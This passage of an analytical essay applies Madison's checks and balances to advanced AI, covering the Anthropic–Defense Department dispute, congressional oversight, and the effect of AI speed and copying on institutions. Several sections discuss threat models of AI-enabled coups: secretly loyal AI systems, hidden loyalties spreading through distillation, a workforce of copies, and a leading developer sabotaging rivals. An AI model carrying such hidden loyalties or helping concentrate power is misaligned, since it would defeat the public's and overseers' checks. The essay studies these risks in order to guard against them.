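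Congress is badly prepared for this. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Rozenshtein wants to restore the office, expand Congress's research service, give courts access to AI experts and create an inspector general for AI with clearance to see classified systems. He admits that agencies can capture their inspectors general. Presidents can also dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

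The legislature's access to AI must not depend on the executive. If Congress rented its models from a company, the executive could cut off its access with an export order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June. Running models on its own computers would be safer, but equal access makes the weights harder to protect, because every extra copy gives thieves another target.

Davidson and his co-authors also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one company's AI, if it has a hidden loyalty, cannot take over all of them. But the more suppliers a government has, the less it matters when one of them refuses to help, as Anthropic found in 2026.

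### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025. In September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Citing Anthropic's court filing, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

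According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until the 27th to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose a contract with the department worth up to 200 million dollars, and the label also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

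Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describe the rulings:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
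| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" compromising a security system | "Any person" manipulating a product or its data |
| Why the department acted, according to the judges | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated due process | Broke the rules, but made no difference |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

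Both courts had the same facts. The majority in Washington said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add more restrictions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and might supply updates.

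Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can bar Claude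 from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the California ruling still blocks the broader ban.

The refusal has not stopped the department from using AI in war. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) says that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

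### A check on the government, or a company overruling it?

Anthropic arguably acted as a Madisonian check when it refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons and automated surveillance. An autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who might refuse to fire, and automated surveillance replaces officials who might object to watching their neighbours. If AI does these jobs, its developer gains some of those people's power to refuse. The government did not choose Anthropic's managers, and the company stated its limits openly and accepted a large loss to keep them. It could not impose its policy on the country, because the department was free to buy from someone else.

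The department's "all lawful uses" standard may also protect people less than it seems to. The executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and much of the evidence is secret. The law itself may permit a great deal. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such purchases into detailed records of millions of people.

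The case against begins with elections. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, while nobody outside Anthropic elected its founders. A company's limits on autonomous weapons are a defence policy, even if they are wise. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would rule out much of what military suppliers do. (That is a broader list than the two limits in Anthropic's court filing.)

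Companies will also refuse for reasons that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, while Ukrainian officials thought he had protected ships firing missiles at their cities. Madison wrote in Federalist 10 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", and companies will not always have enlightened chief executives either.

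Both arguments are strong, and they are partly about different things. Anthropic's refusal is countervailing power. It meets the conditions of independence and, at least in 2026, motive, but its means are weak because other suppliers are willing to sell for the uses it refuses. It has no basis in common rules, since no law specifies which uses a supplier may refuse or requires anyone to hear its reasons. A government that treats the refusal as one company's opinion and buys elsewhere is within its rights.

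Blacklisting is different because it makes other companies afraid to refuse contract terms. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that rejects a term risks losing the business of every contractor that uses its products for military work. The public might badly want some of the threatened companies to keep their limits on how their products are used. Henderson's reading of the law would let the department drop a supplier but not punish it for being open about its limits.

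Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A supplier whose model refused to break those limits would then be following a public rule, and the "all lawful uses" formula would protect more people. But the president could veto the bill, and Rozenshtein doubts that Congress could override him. The limits would have a better chance as part of the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

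### Local vetoes and expiry dates

Two proposals from 2026 go beyond particular disputes and would redesign control over AI on constitutional lines. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call their plan Madisonian. They treat AI, the gorilla of the title, as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and companies. They mean that AI now makes decisions and shapes behaviour on a scale that only institutions used to reach, not that it is conscious or a legal person.

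One proposal would spread some powers widely and hold others centrally. Communities could veto an AI system in their area after studying its likely effects. An AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it, and people could override its decisions where the stakes are high. Independent central bodies could subpoena documents and impose penalties. AI would not be allowed to decide some matters, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Public AI infrastructure would keep governments and citizens from depending entirely on companies.

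The expiry dates are the most Madisonian part, because they work like the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. An AI system that a government adopts in an emergency then ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. Its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas without an expiry date its critics would need one to end it, and perhaps two thirds to override a veto.

AI fits Madison's scheme less well as a fourth rival, because his rivals were people with offices to lose. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors say AI can check the state, but their examples are that it outpaces regulation and undermines legitimacy through misinformation. Neither restrains a government in the public interest. They admit that AI's authority comes entirely from the people who delegate to it, so it makes more sense to ask who those people are and who can refuse them.

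They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. A local veto could cause such delays. If a health system needed the consent of 50 districts and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one refusal. The health system could leave out the districts that refused, but an AI service that people reach over the internet has no clear local boundary to enforce.

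### Libraries and the right to leave

Stanger wants AI companies to let people move their accumulated history to a rival, just as they can keep a phone number when they change provider. In her view, being able to leave makes a person a citizen rather than a subject. Her plan would also require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and would leave the rest open to everyone. Operators would prove which software they were running and would be unable to read what users did with it.

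Stanger proposes a federation of small AI systems, run by local institutions and linked by shared technical standards. A county historical society, for example, might run a system that answers questions from its archive and cites the box and folder. Its computing power would be capped, and the society's board would have to renew the system's charter every three years. Stanger would begin with civil-society groups such as libraries, because she thinks universities depend too much on AI companies for computing power to be able to govern those companies. She estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost up to $1.5 billion over three years, and the whole system $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

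She cites Taiwan as evidence that citizens can make such decisions. In 2024 its government chose 447 people by lottery to discuss fraudulent investment adverts that used faked videos. Many at first favoured making platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed labels on AI-generated content, and parliament passed a related law within months. This shows that ordinary people can deliberate well when a government invites them and listens, but not that they could restrain a government unwilling to listen.

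The four conditions bring out different weaknesses in the two plans:

| Condition | Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Stanger |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Oversight bodies are independent in name, with no rule on who appoints or pays them | Local boards are independent of AI companies, but many libraries need government money |
| Means | Local vetoes, expiry dates and subpoenas | Users can leave, and boards can close their own systems |
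| Motive | Strong for residents affected by a system, uncertain for the overseers | Strong for boards protecting their own users, weak beyond that |
| Common rules | New laws at local and national level | Shared technical standards, with no stated body to enforce them |

Librarians can have a motive to resist government demands. In 2005 the FBI ordered Library Connection, a library group in Connecticut, to hand over records of computer use and forbade it to tell anyone. Four librarians sued, and in 2006 the FBI withdrew the demand. But libraries can be vulnerable. In March 2025 Trump ordered the federal agency that supports them to cut its work to the legal minimum.

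Stanger's plan relies mostly on users' ability to leave, which protects them better than it protects third parties. A user who dislikes how a company handles private conversations can switch to another, but someone whom a police department watches with AI is not the company's customer and can't leave. The plan in *The Digital Gorilla* protects such people better, because a town could veto the system and a review board could revoke emergency powers.

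Neither plan covers who would appoint the people with the power to refuse, or what would happen if a government ignored them. Stanger's identity checks raise the same problem, because whoever ran them could decide who gets the strongest capabilities and might shut out critics. Military use is even harder to control this way, because towns cannot veto classified systems they don't know about.

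## Speed, copying and a decisive lead

Madison could assume that an official who tried to seize power would move no faster than the people trying to stop him, would need many helpers, and would face rivals of roughly his own strength. He also wrote for a country an ocean away from the great powers of Europe, so a slow government was less dangerous for it than for them. Advanced AI could undermine all of these assumptions.

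### Checks that work at human speed

Laws, courts, elections and social norms keep power in check today, and they evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels", Rose Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that they would still work if someone poured vast amounts of AI labour into politics. A small group might get past a check before anyone had time to use it.

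Courts already struggle to keep up with presidents. The ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs came a little over a year after the first of them took effect. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and he thought this was a good reason for having a single president. If AI systems can carry out an order in minutes, the president's advantage in speed over Congress and the courts grows.

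A legislature can act quickly, as South Korea's did in voting down martial law, but in that case everyone could see the soldiers. Hadshar worries as much about changes that people would fail to notice, because outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most compute, or what deals companies and officials have made. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated, and that even most rich people don't, because they would lose influence too. Hadshar answered that rich people often fail to act on interests they share, and that some would accept a great deal of money to stay quiet.

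One reply to the argument from speed is that the slower branches can use AI too, but this would speed up only part of their work. Suppose a lawsuit takes 300 days, 200 of them spent on reading, research and writing. If AI made that part ten times faster, the case would still take 120 days, because the other side needs notice and the judges have to hear arguments and persuade each other.

A better reply is to require approval in advance, because a court that reviews an act afterwards may act too late. Congress's power over money works this way. A check can also be an automatic rule that operates at machine speed. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. During the fall, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in one widely used futures contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied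 and began to rise. But a rule that detects an abuse of power is much harder to write than one that detects a falling price.

Approval in advance can also turn into a formality. The secret American court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists approved more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and refused about a dozen. Its defenders say officials amend or withdraw weak applications before the judges refuse them, which may be true, but outsiders can't verify it. An approver who receives thousands of requests a day will probably use AI to sort them, and the quality of the check will then depend on that AI.

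### People need allies

Madison pointed out that rule by force takes many willing people. Hadshar notes that invading a country or running a company the size of Amazon does too, which limits how outrageous such projects can be. Hiring is also limited because workers have particular skills, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising more people takes decades. Someone with enough money and chips could immediately run more copies of an AI system, and Hadshar expects the copies to coordinate better than people do. Wealth would then buy labour, and labour would produce more wealth, much faster than today.

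The need for allies protects people in another way, because recruiting is hard to hide. A general who plans a coup has to sound out other officers, and any of them may reveal the plan. Someone who starts another thousand copies of a model doesn't have to tell anyone, so the rival offices would have to detect the expansion themselves.

They could do so by watching compute, since every copy needs a chip to run on. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips and each can run five copies of a capable model, giving it a workforce of a million. An executive who quietly diverted 1 per cent of the chips would have 10,000 workers nobody else knew about, but an inspector with the usage records could find them. Control over compute could therefore provide some of the check on power that the need for allies has always provided, though the check would weaken as better software lets each chip run more copies.

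Copies might also drift apart, since copies that do different jobs learn different things. Some people hope that AI systems will come to check one another because each would have reason to fear any other that grew too strong, but this is speculative. The copies start with the same training, so they share its blind spots and any loyalty that someone has hidden in it. Madison also relied on officeholders having a personal stake in their offices, and a system that its developer can retrain has nothing like that stake.

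Automation could also weaken what Madison considered the primary control on government, its dependence on the people. Governments depend on workers because workers can strike and pay taxes. Hadshar compares a state that lived on revenue from AI companies to one that lives on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Perhaps Norway's institutions were strong enough to withstand the oil money, or perhaps 30 per cent was too little to hurt them.

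Pensioners don't strike, and they pay less tax than workers, yet they vote and politicians court them, so political rights don't rest on work alone. Hadshar thinks a few people with the best AI could make the decisions that matter while elections continue, and she doesn't expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. Her argument depends on AI doing most human work, which it does not yet do, and she says she would not fear extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level.

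### One model behind every office

Suppose a congressional committee, a court and an inspector general each use AI to look for unlawful orders, and each system misses 20 per cent of them. If the systems fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of unlawful orders get past all three. If all three offices use the same model, the systems will tend to miss the same orders, and up to 20 per cent could get through. Even a shared model that missed only 5 per cent could let through about six times as many as the three independent systems.

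The offices would have lost their independence through a purchasing decision. A reader of the constitution would find nothing wrong, because the offices would still have separate appointments, separate powers and their own reasons to resist.

Buying from different suppliers may not give a government independent models, because different products can have a common origin. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought describes how an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one secretly loyal system, or of variants that companies had adapted from it for different uses. The same disloyal AI researchers could even have designed systems that are otherwise unrelated. A government that wants independent models therefore has to ask who trained each one and what they trained it on. Distillation makes this harder, because a model from another country may have learned some of its judgements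 from an American one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress by learning from other companies' models, though several of the laboratories deny it.

Auditors can test models for hidden loyalties, but Hadshar notes that this has a drawback. A well-meaning company might secretly keep the ability to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. If auditors found and removed this ability, they would protect the government from the company but leave the public with one less protection against the government.

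A legislature that ran a model with public weights on its own machines would be the most independent, but its AI would be behind the best available. On 3 December 2026 the best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

### How far apart the developers are

No office could adequately defend itself against a rival with far better AI, because the rival might hack the other offices, outwit them or no longer need their consent. Forethought's researchers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

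So far no developer has come close to a decisive lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After it lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, The Decoder reports. In March 2026 the top American companies were also close together on a chess-style rating based on people's choices between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. Under the usual chess formula, a 22-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 per cent of the time.

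The top-ranked model kept changing in the autumn. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, after OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year (PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

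The gap between countries is wider. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14, and that models with public weights have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Estimates for late 2026 differ. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have made distillation harder. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and Raschka estimated that the same Kimi model was about three months behind.

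All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they keep some capabilities from most customers. OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. For Madison's purposes, the important gap is between the best model anyone has and the best one that a court or legislature can use. Nobody publishes a measure of this gap, but it is certainly larger than the gap between the top two companies' public models.

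### Whether automated research would widen the gaps

A short lead in time could become a large lead in capability if AI took over AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. Forethought's report compares that progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years later.

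The table shows how this would affect a rival that started four months behind. It measures progress in months at the old rate, counting from when research becomes fully automatic. For simplicity, I assume that each developer gets one burst of four months and then returns to the old rate.

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
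| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The gap grows to three years and then closes, so the leader loses its enormous advantage after a few months unless it uses that time to stop the rival catching up. Forethought lists several ways it could do this, including buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. If the fast progress lasted longer than four months, the gap would stay at three years while both developers kept up that pace.

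Davidson's estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it leaves a 60 per cent chance that progress would be slower. No such burst has appeared so far. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, even though developers have used more and more AI in their own research. This is only weak evidence against Davidson's estimate, which concerns full automation. It is stronger evidence against the view that partial automation has already let a leader pull away.

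Forethought's own report gives reasons to expect more developers near the frontier, though it finds them weaker than the reasons to expect fewer. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so smaller companies can often match the leaders a year or two later. Thieves may copy model weights, and growing profits will attract new companies. One reason to expect fewer developers is that the cost of a leading model grows about 2.5-fold each year. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* leaves open whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would become, in effect, a world government, or whether bottlenecks would slow progress so that competitors soon caught up.

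Rules set in advance could limit the lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests making the leader sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of its best one. If spending grows 2.5 times a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows about 7.5 times a year, so a tenfold gap is roughly 14 months of progress. In a burst nine times as fast, the leader would cover those 14 months in about seven weeks and would then have to start sharing. A rule based on compute would therefore require sharing sooner as research speeds up, whereas a rule that required sharing after a year would not.

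Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because only the leader knows how good its methods are. It would also put powerful weights in more hands, which would make theft more likely.

### Checks and the race between countries

A country that divides control over AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Deadlock among keyholders is one cause, but even checks that work well take time, and the total delay depends on which steps need review. Suppose a review takes a month. If only public release needs review, and the developer keeps training the next model in the meantime, each product reaches customers a month late but the delays don't add up. If the developer needs approval before using one model to help build the next, and it builds three generations a year, the delays add up to three months a year. An average American lead of seven months would then disappear in a little over two years, if China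 lost no time of its own.

Developers now face the least outside control over how they use AI internally. A check there would add the most to safety, but it would also put a developer at the greatest disadvantage in a race.

Forethought points out that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead has room to slow down at a dangerous moment. By the same reasoning, the export controls that hold Chinese developers back could give the United States time for slower, more careful decisions. But governments may not use a lead that way. If a president has justified a project by the need to beat China, pausing it becomes politically harder, however large the lead.

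### One project or several

Some Americans want the government to combine the country's leading AI work in a single project. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Supporters hope a single project would end the race between American companies, pool their chips and leave one set of model weights to protect instead of many.

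Forethought doubted that these benefits would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow the American project down. A single project would have fewer systems to secure, but it would be a more tempting target, and the government could help several companies defend themselves. Competition can also be useful, since companies scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

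The paper's greater concern was power. If no other project had similar ability, hardly anyone outside would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or find a hidden loyalty. The project would have less reason to sell its best services, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, partly because there is only one president to deal with.

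A single project could have internal checks, such as independent reports on its capabilities, limits on lobbying, and competing companies that sell access to its models. Forethought considered these less reliable than rivalry because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and therefore "easier to go back on". A project that abolishes its own safety board may lose nothing, whereas a company that stops competing loses customers straight away.

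Madison's design is a partial answer to this, because the branches of the American government check one another inside one body. These checks have lasted because each branch is fairly independent of the others, and because the states and the public hold power outside the national government. A safety board lacks that independence if the project's director can dismiss its members. An internal check would be more secure if, for example, other companies owned the chips and the project's funding ended every two years unless Congress renewed it. Even then, it would work only while the project still needed other people's chips and money. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had "huge amounts of power". No constitution has ever had to restrain an office so much more capable than all the others.

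Rivalry between companies fails in a different way, because none of them can stop another from training a dangerous model. One reply to Forethought compares each project to a draw from an urn that contains some disasters. If each project had an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the risk would be 3 per cent with one project and 14 per cent with five. The comparison exaggerates the difference if the danger lies in methods that all developers share, since the projects would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes that a single project would be as careful without competitors watching it. But the basic point is sound, since competing with a reckless company does not necessarily make it safer.

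Forethought concluded that one project would probably be worse, but called the question very uncertain. It said its view might change if, for example, China lacked the chips to speed up in response. The tighter controls of 2026 make that more plausible than when the paper came out, though Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that Chinese developers are still close. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also describes three leading American companies facing dozens of Chinese ones, so an American project that outdid any one of them would soon face another.

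The paper also held that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several, and it sketched two mixed arrangements. In one, a central project would only train the basic models and test their safety, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In the other, companies would go on competing but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second is closer to Madison's design because it keeps rival companies and puts them under a common rule. It also gives the central body a great deal of power, so the questions about who appoints and pays an evaluator's members apply to that body too.

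Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer an international version based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought describes the idea as treating AGI like commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. An international body would govern development but contract the work out to several companies of similar ability. Intelsat's original voting rules also show how a dominant country can accept limits. The American member held about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so the United States could block any decision but could not pass an important one alone.

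Hadshar thinks a joint project would be risky even if it included many countries, because a single body, designed from scratch, would decide whether anyone could check its power. Including several companies in the project would limit the damage if the design failed, but she accepts that this protection depends on there being no very large intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. If one company went through that first, the others could no longer match it, and the international body would be left governing a single developer.
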